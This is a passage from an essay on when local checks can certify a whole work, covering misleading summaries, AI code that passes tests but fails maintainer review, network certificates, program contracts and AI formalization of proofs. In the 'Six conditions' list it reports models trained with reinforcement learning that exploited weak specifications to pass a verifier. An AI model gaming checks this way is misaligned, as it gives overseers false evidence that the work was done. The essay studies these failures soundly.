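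This is a convincing argument against inspecting components one by one and adding up the results, but it doesn't rule out local checks. Engineers can also write down what each component assumes about the others, called a contract, and check those assumptions. Leveson's own method starts from the accidents to avoid and works down to what each component must do to prevent them. A check on the valve can then test something that matters to the plant, but only because somebody has thought about the whole plant first.

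### True statements that mislead

A work can also be *misleading*, which means its statements are true but their selection or order leads readers to believe something false. The report on the phone app stated the false income figure in its text, but a misleading work may contain no false sentences.

A writer might report that Mike is violent towards Amy, Amy breaks up with Mike, and Amy goes out with John. If the writer moves the last event to the beginning, the same facts suggest that Amy provoked the violence.

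*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) uses a story like this to introduce MontageLie, a benchmark of 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes, each with several misleading versions. GPT-4o mini split each accurate summary into events, and a program shuffled them. The model then wrote a new text by adding the events one at a time, as if each happened next. The difficulty depends on how many pairs of events are reversed. Moving the outing to the front of Amy's story reverses two of the three pairs. The easiest lies in the benchmark reverse 80% to 90% of the pairs, and the subtlest reverse only 5% to 15%.

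People checked 200 of the lies. At every level of difficulty, at least 98% left the individual events intact and at least 96% changed the overall meaning.

Zheng and colleagues then tested methods that score how faithful a text is to its source. One of these, FactScore, splits a text into single facts, checks each against the source, and combines the results. The table shows the percentage chance that each method rates an accurate summary above a misleading one, so 50 is no better than guessing.

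| Method | What it judges | Easiest lies | Subtlest lies | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactScore | one fact at a time | 50.85 | 49.65 | 50.45 |
| AlignScore | one sentence at a time | 56.51 | 56.30 | 56.63 |
| GPT-4o mini | the whole text | 68.77 | 58.57 | 64.23 |

FactScore also used GPT-4o mini, so the gap of almost 14 points between the top and bottom rows comes from how the two methods use the model. Splitting had the opposite effect on the triangles of sums in Fang and colleagues' tests, where it nearly doubled a model's score. An addition is right or wrong regardless of what surrounds it, whereas the lies in MontageLie are entirely in how the facts relate to one another. A newer model would probably score much higher than 64 when reading the whole text, but it could do little for FactScore, because it would receive one true fact at a time and be right to pass each one.

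The selection of facts can mislead readers, just as their order can. A summary of ten drug trials could accurately describe the three in which patients improved and leave out the other seven. Selection overlaps with omission, but the missing trials don't leave a gap in a stated argument. The summary can mislead without stating any conclusion about the drug, because readers will draw one themselves.

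### Code that passes its tests

In software, we can measure the difference between work that passes its checks and work that people accept. Many projects have both automated tests and *maintainers*, who decide which proposed changes to merge into the program. A test runs the program instead of inspecting one small part of it, so it isn't strictly a local check. But when every test passes, as when every local check passes, it is easy to conclude that the work is right because nothing has failed.

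METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three well-known Python projects to review 296 changes written by AI agents. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses automated tests to grade solutions to real problems from such projects. The agents ran on five models, the newest being Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

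Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore reports every rate as a share of 68%, so a model whose changes they accepted 34% of the time gets a score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. On average, the models' scores were 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than under the tests.

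Many of these rejections were for reasons other than wrong results, such as style or the project's conventions. In other cases, the change broke other code or didn't solve the original problem. METR points out that the agents had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their changes after a review. The models are also old by now. So the study shows that passing tests is a poor substitute for a maintainer's judgement, but it doesn't show that AI agents can't write acceptable code.

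Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that tests from a project's history may reject correct solutions because they were written to confirm one particular change.

FrontierCode is meant to test for what maintainers want. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) explains how maintainers of 36 open-source projects turned their own standards into grading criteria. One task is to create a function, LOG_WARNING, that adds the label "warning:" to a message and prints it to the error output, and to use it for every warning in the program. When a warning ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through the function and printed the rest directly to the error output.

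Users would see the same text either way, so no test of the program's current behaviour can distinguish the two versions. But if somebody later changed LOG_WARNING to write to a file, the first line of a long warning would go to the file and the other lines would still appear on the screen. The code fails the maintainer's criteria because it works only as long as two separate parts of the program happen to print to the same place. The Polar Lander's software similarly looked fine until the legs unfolded during the flight.

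The second version of the benchmark, from October 2026, has larger tasks and puts more weight on requirements that an agent has to infer. Its reference solutions change 67% more files on average than those in the earlier version. Cognition reports that Claude Opus 5.5, the best model at the launch, scored 45.5% on the new version, down from 54.6% on the earlier one. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% in November, according to *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026). A change scores zero if it fails any criterion that would block a merge, and otherwise it earns credit for each criterion it meets, including those about quality, so 49.1% isn't the share of the model's changes that maintainers would merge.

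A maintainer's approval doesn't certify a change either. While preparing the tasks, Cognition's reviewers often found overlooked cases in code that the projects had already merged, and one automated audit found a security hole. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution now differs from the change the project accepted.

### Would it help to write everything down?

A defender of local checking could reply that each of these failures came from an unwritten assumption, not from a limit of the method. Once the assumption is written down, it can be checked like any other part, just as the running balance made a long sum checkable. Cognition's experience gives this view some support. Its team finds that models have become very good at following long, careful specifications but struggle to infer what users want and to respect unstated constraints.

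The sentence that would have prevented a failure is always easy to name afterwards, so a fairer test is whether someone could have been expected to write it beforehand and whether a local check could then have confirmed it.

The reply works well for equivocation. If the report on the phone app had defined "registered account" and "active customer" and used those terms throughout, the third reviewer would have seen that one figure was a number of accounts and the other an amount per customer, and would have refused to multiply them. Reviewers can check one section at a time that each term is used as defined. Somebody still has to notice which words need to be split into separate terms, but a careful author can do most of this in advance.

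The reply also works for Mars Climate Orbiter, where the engineers had already written the assumption down but had no check on it. The Polar Lander is harder because somebody had to look at both the legs and the software to see that the assumption mattered. Anyone who unfolded the legs on a test stand could have found out that "the legs send this signal only at touchdown" was false. But the programmers had no obvious reason to doubt it, and an engineer who worked only on the legs had no obvious reason to think that anyone depended on it. With 100 components there are 4,950 pairs to consider, and some failures involve three or more components.

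Misleading order is easy to deal with, at least in a story. If the author puts the events in a numbered list by date, a checker only needs to confirm that each event happened before the next one. If the violence came before the break-up and the break-up before the outing, then the violence came before the outing. A hundred events take 99 checks, instead of the 4,950 needed to compare every pair. DoveScore, a method that Zheng and colleagues propose, partly does this by checking the order of events along with the facts. It did over 8% better than the other methods that split up the text, but only about as well as GPT-4o mini reading the whole text.

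The reply works less well for omissions, because it requires a list of everything the work should contain, so that a missing item shows up as an unticked line. Sometimes a program can produce the list. For instance, it could find every function that reads the name field, and a reviewer could then check them one by one. But a list of everything that might go wrong in a chemical plant can have omissions too, just like the work it is meant to check, and checking each entry would not reveal them.

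A good list of criteria takes a lot of effort to write, even for one change to a program. The maintainers who built FrontierCode spent more than 40 hours on each task, in projects they already knew well. As part of that work, they played a lazy or hostile programmer and tried to get a high score with a deliberately wrong solution. Lu and colleagues included this step because it exposes criteria that need improving, which suggests that experts don't write down everything they care about on the first attempt.

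The reply is weakest for selection. The unwritten assumption behind the summary of the drug trials is that nothing left out would change the reader's mind. The author could add that sentence, but a checker couldn't confirm it from any small part of the summary. A partial remedy in medicine is to register trials before they begin, so that a checker can go through the register and see whether each one appears in the summary. This turns selection into an omission from a known list. A report on whether to build a dam has no such register, because nobody can list in advance every fact that might change a reader's mind.

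## Which global properties can be checked locally

Vague language causes many failures in informal work, but exact parts can also fail to fit together. Three small tables are enough to show this.

### Three tables that can't all be right

Ann, Ben and Cara each work either days or nights. Three managers each keep a table for two of these workers, listing every combination of shifts that occurs.

| Table | Combinations that occur |
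|---|---|
| Ann and Ben | day and day; night and night |
| Ben and Cara | day and day; night and night |
| Ann and Cara | day and night; night and day |

The global claim is that all three tables come from one complete rota. A checker who compares any two finds no conflict. The top two, for example, both have Ben on days in one row and on nights in the other, and a rota in which all three people always work together would produce both. But the three tables together require Ann to work the same shift as Ben, Ben the same shift as Cara, and Ann a different shift from Cara, so no rota fits them all. *Gamma Acyclicity, Annotated Relations, and Consistency Witness Functions* (Atserias and Kolaitis, 2025) uses an equivalent example with zeros and ones.

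In 1983 Beeri, Fagin, Maier and Yannakakis proved that comparing pairs of tables is enough exactly when the pattern of overlaps has no cycles. Without a cycle, tables that agree in pairs always come from one complete table, but any cycle allows a set of tables in which every pair agrees and no complete table could produce them all. According to Atserias and Kolaitis (2020), in *Consistency, Acyclicity, and Positive Semirings*, Vorob'ev had published a corresponding theorem about probabilities in 1962, which the database researchers apparently didn't know about.

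If the last table covered Cara and Dan instead, the tables would form a chain, and any row for Ann and Ben could be extended to everyone. The next table agrees with the first about Ben, so it has a row with Ben on the same shift, and that row gives a shift for Cara. The last table then gives a shift for Dan in the same way. Each new table has to match only one earlier choice, so a matching row always exists. In the original example, the last table has to match the choices for both Ann and Cara, and comparing two tables at a time doesn't test for that.

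For tables with more columns, a mechanical test can check for cycles. It repeatedly deletes any column that appears in only one table and any table whose columns all appear in another. If everything is deleted, the pattern has no cycle. The test deletes the whole chain, but it deletes nothing from the three original tables because each column appears in two of them and no table's columns all appear in another.

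Adding a fourth table, with columns for all three people, removes the cycle because it contains the columns of every small table. If the fourth table agrees with each small table, it certifies the global claim, since it is the rota claimed to exist. For the impossible tables above, nobody can fill in such a table. But a complete table for 30 people could have 2³⁰ rows, or about a billion.

*Structure and Complexity of Bag Consistency* (Atserias and Kolaitis, 2020) proves that the theorem also holds for tables that count how often each combination occurs. Suppose a statistics office publishes counts by age and region, by region and income, and by age and income. The tables overlap in a cycle, and deciding whether any population could produce all three is NP-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem in NP.

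When the overlaps between parts form a cycle, comparing the parts in pairs isn't enough to certify the whole. The cycle isn't itself a mistake, unlike the circular proofs that the Fermat team had to rule out.

### Numbers on the stairs

Atserias and Kolaitis compare such cases to M. C. Escher's lithograph *Ascending and Descending*, in which each flight of stairs goes up from the last, yet the stairs form a closed loop. If Escher had written each step's height on it, at least one number would have been wrong. Local certification uses numbers the same way in networks whose nodes see only their neighbours.

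Local checks alone can't confirm that a connected network of computers forms a line. If the network is actually a loop, every computer has two neighbours, just like a computer in the middle of a line, so none can detect the error. Feuilloley shows that giving the computers different identifiers doesn't help, because whatever a computer could see in the loop could also appear in some line. Local checks can confirm that the network is a loop and not a line, since the computers at the ends of a line have only one neighbour.

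Numbering the computers lets them tell a line from a loop using only local checks. Each computer in a line gets a number equal to its distance from one end. A computer numbered 0 checks that it has only one neighbour, numbered 1. Every other computer checks that one neighbour's number is lower by 1 and that any second neighbour's is higher by 1. In a loop, a computer with the smallest number always fails its check, whatever numbers a forger picks.

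Korman, Kutten and Peleg began the systematic study of such labels. One of their basic tools is a certificate for a *spanning tree*, a set of links that connects every node without forming a cycle. For example, six computers might pass on software updates. Each gets updates from one neighbour, its *parent*, unless it is a *root*, which has no parent. The global claim is that there is only one root and that its updates reach all six computers. Each computer's label gives the root's identifier and the computer's distance from the root.

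| Computer | Neighbours | Parent | Root in label | Distance in label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3 | none | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1, 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1, 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2, 5, 6 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 3, 4, 6 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 4, 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |

Every computer checks that its neighbours' labels name the same root as its own. A computer with a parent also checks that its distance is one more than its parent's. A computer without a parent checks that its distance is 0 and that its label names itself as the root.

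These checks certify the claim. A route from any computer that goes from parent to parent must end at a computer without a parent, because the distance falls by 1 at each step and can't go below 0. That computer is the root named in its own label. Since all neighbours agree on the root and the network is connected, every label names the same one.

Suppose computer 4 takes its updates from 5, 5 from 6, and 6 from 4. Each still has exactly one parent, so a local check without labels finds no error, but the three never receive anything new. With labels, the distance at 4 would have to be one more than at 5, two more than at 6 and three more than at 4 itself, which is impossible. If 4 is instead marked as a second root, its label must list 4 as the root while computer 1's label lists 1, so somewhere between them two neighbours must have labels that list different roots.

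An identifier and a distance each take about log₂ *n* bits in a network of *n* computers, so a million computers need labels of about 40 bits. A tree can also be used to count the computers. Each computer records how many computers get their updates through it, including itself, and checks that its number is one more than the sum of its children's numbers. If every check passes, the root's number is the size of the network.

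### How long the labels must be

If labels are too short, computers can accept a network they should reject. Suppose someone uses three-bit labels to certify that 1,000 computers form a line. Eight possible labels make 64 ordered pairs, and the line has 999 links, so at least one pair occurs on 16 or more links. A forger can cut the line at two of those links that lie far apart and join the ends of the stretch between them. Each computer in the resulting loop reads the same labels as before, so they all accept it. A more elaborate version of this argument covers computers that can also read their neighbours' identifiers. The labels therefore have to grow with the network, though only as fast as log *n*.

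*Locally checkable proofs in distributed computing* (Göös and Suomela, 2016) sorts properties of networks by how many bits of proof they need per node. The table combines these results with those in Feuilloley's survey and leaves out constant factors.

| Global claim | Bits per node |
|---|---|
| The colours already on the nodes differ across every link | 0 |
| Two colours are enough to make linked nodes differ | 1 |
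| The chosen links form a spanning tree | log *n* |
| Two colours are not enough | log *n* |
| Three colours are not enough | at least *n*²/log *n* |
| The network is symmetric | *n*² |

A one-bit label on each node can certify that two colours are enough, because the label can be the node's colour. To certify that two colours are not enough, the labels have to lead to a cycle with an odd number of links, and they must contain numbers to do that, as they did for the loop of computers.

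A network is symmetric if its nodes can trade places in some way that leaves the pattern of links unchanged. Two identical copies of a network joined by a long line form a symmetric network, and this example shows why certifying symmetry requires such long labels. Nodes in the middle of the line get information about the ends only through labels. If the same middle labels worked for two copies of network X and for two copies of a different network Y, a forger could cut both lines there and join the X half to the Y half. Every node would accept, although the two ends no longer matched. So each possible network needs its own middle labels, and there are so many networks that telling them apart takes about *n*² bits.

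Any property can have a certificate of that size, because every label can contain a map of the whole network. Each node checks that its neighbours have the same map and that its own links are drawn correctly, then uses the map to decide whether the property holds. This is sound and complete, but every node does the entire job that the local checks were meant to divide. For a million computers, the map takes more than 60 gigabytes, and every computer has to store it. Similarly, the AI graders that received every earlier paragraph along with the one under review were getting closer to each checking the whole work.

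### Invariants, contracts and witnesses

Engineers use their own versions of these labels. A running balance certifies one list of payments, while a *loop invariant*, a statement that stays true each time a program repeats a set of instructions, can certify the program for every input.

Suppose a program adds up the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. It starts with a total *s* = 0 and a counter *i* = 0. While *i* is below *n*, it increases *i* by 1 and then adds *i* to *s*. The claim is that it ends with *s* = *n*(*n* + 1)/2. A suitable invariant is that *s* = *i*(*i* + 1)/2 and *i* is at most *n*. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SkillForge*, list the three checks that an invariant has to pass:

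- It holds at the start. Here both sides are 0.
- Each repetition preserves it. Adding *i* + 1 to *i*(*i* + 1)/2 gives (*i* + 1)(*i* + 2)/2, which is the same formula for the next value of the counter.
- It implies the claim when the loop stops. At that point *i* isn't below *n*, so it equals *n*.

The three checks cover every *n*, whereas a test covers only one value. Finding the invariant is the hard part. For example, "the total is never negative" would pass the first two checks but is too weak to show that the result is correct.

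Contracts let a verifier check a program one function at a time. *Partial Contracts Suffice* (2026) defines a contract as a precondition that must hold before the function runs, a postcondition that holds afterwards, and a list of what the function may change. When checking a function, the verifier assumes its precondition, relies on the contracts of any functions it calls, and confirms at each call that the called function's precondition holds. The list of changes matters because a function might return the right answer but also reset a counter that its caller is still using.

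*Agentic Model Checking* (2026) gives an example from VibeOS, an AI-generated project. A small function reads four bytes from memory without checking that four are available. A reviewer who sees only this function has to guess whether its callers have checked, and so whether to report a bug. Once the function's contract states that four bytes must be readable, the verifier can test this condition at every call.

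Contracts also need protection against circular support. A function that only calls itself and returns the answer passes a check for the contract "returns an even number", because the outer call meets the contract if the inner call does. It passes for "returns an odd number" in the same way. The two results don't contradict each other, because the function never returns and the contracts cover only what happens if it does. To prove that a function returns, a programmer has to add a number that falls with each call, like Turing's. The distances in a spanning tree serve the same purpose.

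A *certifying algorithm* supplies each answer with a certificate, called a *witness*. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) uses the greatest common divisor of two numbers as an example. Suppose a program returns 18 as the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198, with the witness 18 = 4 × 252 − 5 × 198. The checker confirms that 18 divides both numbers and that the equation is right, without needing to know how the program found the answer. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 must also divide the right-hand side, which is 18, so no common divisor can be larger.

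The designers of LEDA, a software library, adopted this approach for their algorithms in about 1995. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019) explains that an error then goes unnoticed only if the program is wrong and the checker misses it. According to *A proof system for graph (non)-isomorphism verification* (2021), McConnell and colleagues require that it be easy to prove that a valid witness guarantees the answer, and easy to check that a particular witness is valid. A checker can be short enough to verify formally, and the 2013 framework does this.

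### Functions that verify alone and fail together

Someone has to write the contracts, and in 2025 AI models were bad at it. *Local Success Does Not Compose* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced DafnyCOMP, a benchmark of programs written in Dafny, a language whose verifier checks contracts automatically. Each program chains two to five functions, with each function's output becoming the next one's input. The researchers removed the contracts, and the models had to write replacements that let the whole program pass the verifier.

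On earlier benchmarks with single functions, models passed more than 58% of the time. On 300 chains, the best of 13 models passed 7% with eight attempts at each. Xu and colleagues (2026) added 100 branching programs in the final version of the benchmark, where the best result on the chains is only 2%.

Their analysis of 900 failures in the first version attributes 39% to contracts that were too weak or didn't fit together. In one program, a function added up the digits of a number, but the model left out the postcondition that the result is never negative. The next function required a non-negative input. Both functions were correct, but the verifier rightly rejected the program because the contracts didn't rule out a negative number.

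Joining functions explains only part of the drop from 58%. At least one of the earlier benchmarks left the contracts in place and removed other annotations, and DafnyCOMP draws on functions with unusually complicated control flow. All the models Xu and colleagues tested are now old, and later ones have done much better on related tasks, so their inference from the first results that the limitation lay in the models' architecture looks premature.

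In Liu and colleagues' tests, a system built on GPT-5.5 produced verified Dafny code for 91.6% of 178 tasks, with up to five rounds of feedback from the verifier. Each task asked for only a single function, method or lemma. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) offers a closer comparison, with 849 proof tasks from eight verified systems, including an operating system and a memory allocator. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 94% of them, but people had already written the specifications for all the surrounding code, so the model only had to prove that one function met its specification. For 460 of the tasks, human experts had also used helper lemmas. When Yang and colleagues removed these lemmas, the success rate on those tasks fell from 92% to 87%, and on the hardest project it was 41%.

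A model that was strong a year ago could prove most parts once people had stated the interfaces, but it had more trouble when it also had to find the intermediate claims. These tests don't repeat DafnyCOMP, and they don't show how well today's models would write the interfaces themselves.

Two recent systems address the missing postcondition by taking callers' needs into account. In *Function Contracts and Beyond* (2026), an AI agent works down from the callers, collecting their demands on each function before it writes any formal contracts. *VERDICT* (2026) gives each function its own agent, which verifies a contract and then publishes it. If a caller needs a stronger guarantee, its agent sends a demand, and the function's agent accepts if it can prove the property. In the digit example, the demand would be for a non-negative result.

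Contracts in ordinary English give less protection. *Natural Language based Specification and Verification* (2026) has models summarise each function in prose, then use the summaries to look for memory errors in the functions that call it. On one set of test programs, this cut Sonnet 4.6's false alarms from 153 to 96 without any missed errors. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it cut false alarms from 307 to 183 but raised missed errors from 4 to 25. If a summary omits a condition, the mistake can spread to every function that relies on that summary.

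### Secure parts in an insecure system

The whole can lack some properties even when every part has them. A well-known example from security is *noninterference*, which requires that the actions of users with access to secrets don't affect what other users see.

Suppose a program holds a secret bit with the value 0 and publishes a 0. This run alone doesn't show whether the program leaks the secret. It does if it would publish 1 when the secret is 1, but not if it would still publish 0. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) uses its title word for claims like this, which concern the whole set of possible runs. A limit on average response time can be another example. The average over all runs may be under a second even if a few runs take longer, so checking each run against that limit would test the wrong claim.

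They also show how an apparently harmless change can break such a claim. Suppose a system unpredictably outputs 0, 1 or the secret bit. Both outputs are possible whatever the secret is, so the set of possible outputs doesn't depend on it. A programmer then replaces the system with a version that always outputs the secret bit. The old version allowed every output the new one can produce, so the new version passes a check of single runs against the old specification, even though it leaks the whole secret.

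*Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988) examines what happens when secure components are connected. A small example shows the difficulty. Machine A receives secret messages from outside and exchanges secret messages with machine B. Each machine can send any number of them. When they stop, each publicly announces whether the total number of secret messages it sent and received was odd or even.

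Neither announcement alone reveals anything secret, because the machine could always have sent one more message. If three messages arrive at A from outside and A and B exchange six, A has handled nine and announces "odd", while B has handled six and announces "even". The six shared messages count toward both totals, so the announcements differ exactly when the number from outside is odd. Anyone who hears both therefore learns whether that number is odd, which is secret.

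Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that composing components preserves noninterference when there is no feedback between them. As with the shift tables, problems arise only when the connections form a loop, although the two theorems are separate. They also give a way of connecting components that preserves noninterference even with feedback.

Another remedy is to require a stronger property, *observational determinism*, under which public outputs can vary only if public inputs do. The system that picks unpredictably between 0, 1 and the secret fails this requirement, as do the two machines with arbitrary message counts. A verifier can check the property by following two runs side by side, using an invariant that relates them. However, some systems that leak nothing also fail, such as one that publishes a random number.

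### Six conditions

For local checks to certify a global claim at a reasonable cost, these examples suggest six conditions:

1. *The global claim is exact.* Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, rewarded models for Dafny programs that passed the verifier. The verified score rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the models had learned to exploit weak specifications instead of solving the intended problems.
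2. *The interfaces state everything that crosses them.* The digit function's contract left out the sign of its result. The shift tables agreed about each person separately, but no comparison of two tables carried over the fact that Ann and Cara had to work together.
3. *The checks cover every part and every connection.* In the loop of computers 4, 5 and 6, a forger can write the distances 3, 2 and 1, and then only computer 6 objects. A checker who skips it accepts the network. Sampling is safe only if an encoding, such as a PCP, has first spread the error.
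4. *No part supports itself.* The same three computers each have a parent but never receive an update, and the function that calls itself meets any contract.
5. *Each check is sound.* A checker for greatest common divisors that tested only the equation would accept 54 for 252 and 198, since 54 = 12 × 252 − 15 × 198. One that tested only divisibility would accept 9.
6. *The certificates are of manageable size.* Labels that contain the whole map can certify any property of a network, but every node then has to check the whole network.

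The first five conditions make the method sound, by the same argument as for formal proofs. Informal work fails in four ways, and each violates at least one of these conditions. For example, an omission is a gap in coverage, and a misleading selection of facts usually accompanies a claim that nobody has stated exactly.

Certificate size varies with the claim as well as with the author's skill. A better programmer may find a shorter invariant, but no labelling scheme that works for every symmetric network can certify symmetry with fewer than about *n*² bits per node. The checker must then either read the whole network or accept a weaker claim.

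## Putting AI output into forms that can be checked in parts

Most AI output is ordinary prose or code without proofs. Local checks can certify it only after it has been rewritten with exact claims, stated dependencies and a certificate short enough to check. AI systems now do much of this rewriting, very well for mathematics, fairly well for some software and only partly for everything else.

### Mathematics

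People translated the proof of the Kepler conjecture into a formal proof by hand, which took about 20 work-years and produced about 500,000 lines, according to Hales, who led the project. *Autoformalization*, in which an AI system reads a paper and writes the formal proof, became practical in 2026. In January, Josef Urban reported 130,000 lines of formal topology in two weeks. In March, the company Math Inc. formalized the solution of the sphere-packing problem in 24 dimensions in about 500,000 lines, later pruned to about 200,000. Anthropic announced its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem on 4 September.

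In *Automatic Textbook Formalization*, Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues (2026) give an unusually full account of the cost. They used about 30,000 agents, all running Claude 4.5 Opus, to formalize a graduate textbook of more than 500 pages in a week. This cost about $100,000, or roughly $300 for each of the 340 main theorems and definitions. They think a team of experts would cost at least as much in salaries. About half the input went to agents that a restart cut off, and they expect a better-run project could cost between a third and a tenth as much with the same models.

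Smaller formalizations are already cheap. In an experiment mentioned in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, agents on three personal subscriptions took three days to formalize Vinogradov's theorem that every large enough odd number is the sum of three primes. *Beyond the Library* (2026) reports an average cost of about $5 per problem on a $200 subscription, although that figure probably reflects competition problems more than research papers.

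Formalizing the results a paper cites can take far more work than formalizing the paper itself. In May 2026, the company Logical Intelligence formalized the whole paper on OpenAI's counterexample to a conjecture of Erdős, less than a week after Kevin Buzzard first asked whether the counterexample had a Lean proof. But the Lean theorem was conditional. It proved only that the counterexample follows from a deep result in number theory, whose own proof takes over 100 pages. A month later, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI removed that assumption by steering a model through three weeks of work that produced 1.2 million lines of Lean. *Beyond the Library* formalizes the main theorems of seven papers, but only two of its proofs need no axioms beyond Lean's own.

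Gloeckle and colleagues estimate that mathematicians would need 1,000 to 10,000 formalized textbooks to state most modern research theorems. At $100,000 per textbook, formalizing them would cost between $100 million and $1 billion. Every later paper could then use the same textbooks.

Lean checks the proofs, but somebody still has to judge the definitions and statements. The hardest definition in the textbook project was the Bender–Knuth involution, which rearranges the numbers in a table and takes the book five pages to define. Agents wrote two definitions of it for different parts of the book, and both were wrong. One ignored a matching rule and flipped every entry it could, while the other applied the rule but flipped some of the wrong entries. Agents proved the lemmas that happened to be true of a wrong definition, and for the false ones they left counterexamples and comments but didn't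 trace the problem back to the definition. People had to interrupt the run a few times and start new agents to investigate what was blocking progress. All 340 targets eventually had proofs. Gloeckle and colleagues spot-checked the key statements and accept that some of the others may not match the book.

Authors can do this checking for their own papers without becoming Lean experts. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Mitchell Taylor (2026) estimates needing about ten hours of classes to check confidently that AI systems had formalized Taylor's papers correctly. Taylor also uses formal proofs as checkpoints. A paper of over 100 pages on differential equations typically splits into five or six parts that must fit together at the end, and an author who has a formal proof of one part can take more risks with the next.

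### Errors that formalization exposed

Buzzard describes two cases from July in *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026). In the first, Buzzard had Claude Fable and ChatGPT write an exposition of an area of algebra from classic papers, then gave it to Logos, a company with a formalization tool. Logos found an explicit counterexample to one of the claims, an error Buzzard had missed when reading the text. Buzzard points out that a proof that a claim is false is much more useful than a complaint that the argument is hard to follow.

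In the other case, a colleague sent Buzzard a 12-page AI-written document that claimed to answer a 60-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck. Buzzard refused to read it and asked for a Lean version. Four hours later, he received a 1,076-line file. In under five minutes, he confirmed that its main statement used only concepts from Mathlib, that it correctly expressed the claimed result, and that the proof compiled. Reading the 12 pages of unfamiliar algebra would have taken him far longer and left him less confident in the result.

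The system in *Beyond the Library* also exposed a gap in a human-written proof published at STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. Such a system has to supply every step that a written proof leaves out, so it will sometimes find a step that doesn't hold.

These projects differ in how much of a paper they cover. *LeanMarathon* (2026) takes a paper and a separate file of target statements, so the system can't choose what it proves. It formalized seven theorems from two papers, covering four Erdős problems, and the longest file had 14,592 lines. *Paper2Lean* (2026) aims to turn whole papers into connected Lean projects and tested this on 20 optimization papers. If it follows each paper closely, its output is more useful to someone who wants to cite a lemma, because a proof of the main theorem alone can bypass the paper's own lemmas.

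### Searching for proofs directly

An AI system can also search for a proof directly in Lean, without writing a prose proof first. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system that does this. An agent receives a Lean file with the theorem stated and the proof missing. It writes a draft, reads Lean's error messages and tries again. It can also pass small gaps to AlphaProof, DeepMind's specialised prover.

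The agent solved nine of 353 open Erdős problems, at a computing cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). These results date from May, and OpenAI's October release covered far more problems, but they show how formal checking can reduce the work left to human reviewers. For the Erdős problems, experts had to confirm that nine Lean statements matched the originals. If the agent had written its proofs in prose, they might have had to find the nine good ones among hundreds of plausible failures. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* quotes the team describing formal verification as "a filter for determining which proofs merit human review".

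The OEIS conjectures suit this method because their statements are easy to judge. *OEIS Open* (2026) explains that they generally involve only whole numbers and elementary operations, so their meaning doesn't depend on long chains of definitions. As a mechanical safeguard, Tsoukalas and colleagues required the agent to prove that each formal definition gave the right first few terms of its sequence. They still reviewed the statements by hand before counting the 44.

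### Code with proofs

Software can be made checkable by adding a formal specification and a proof that the program meets it. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested how well AI models could write both the program and the proof from an existing specification. The benchmark has 12,504 specifications in three languages. Models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and 27% in Lean. Part of the difference is probably that Dafny's verifier fills in many proof steps automatically, while a Lean proof has to supply more of them. On an older kind of Dafny task that required only the proof, the best result had risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

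Later systems have worked on whole bodies of code. In Theorem Labs' *lf-lean*, AI models translated *Logical Foundations*, a textbook written for the proof assistant Rocq, into Lean and proved the translations correct. The models completed 97% of its 1,276 statements without human help. People solved six very hard ones in about two working days, and the models then finished the rest. Theorem Labs estimates that the full job would otherwise have taken three person-months.

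The translation took little work partly because nobody had to write a specification. A program generated one from the source, as a theorem that any valid translation has to satisfy. The same method can be used whenever a new version must behave exactly like an old one, for example after a rewrite for speed. It also preserves the old version's mistakes, and it doesn't help with a new feature, because somebody has to decide what the program should do.

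Trying to prove that code is correct can expose bugs that review misses. Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes bugs in the Monad blockchain's software that ordinary review missed but engineers found after writing precise specifications and trying to prove them. One was a case of undefined behaviour in C++, meaning an operation whose result the language doesn't specify, which Claude had missed in an ordinary review. A reviewer can read past a line that takes the next item from a list, but a proof has to establish that there is a next item, and it fails if the code doesn't guarantee one. These are selected examples from the company's own trials, so they don't show how often proofs do better than reviews. Category Labs also reports that a proof about a simplified model of the design can miss faults in code that departs from the model.

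Many programmers may never ask for proofs. In the discussion of *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, one participant expects casual users of AI coding tools to stay with Python and TypeScript, because models handle these languages well, beginners can review the code more easily and most of the supporting tools already exist. That seems reasonable for a holiday-photo organiser, but it is less reasonable for a library that thousands of other programs depend on.

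### Structured reasoning in prose

The *structured proof*, which the computer scientist Leslie Lamport described in *How to Write a Proof* (1995), is more formal than ordinary prose but less formal than Lean. The writer numbers every step and says which earlier steps it uses. A step that isn't obvious gets its own proof, with numbered steps one level down, until each remaining step is easy to confirm. A person checks the proof, and it doesn't require a special language.

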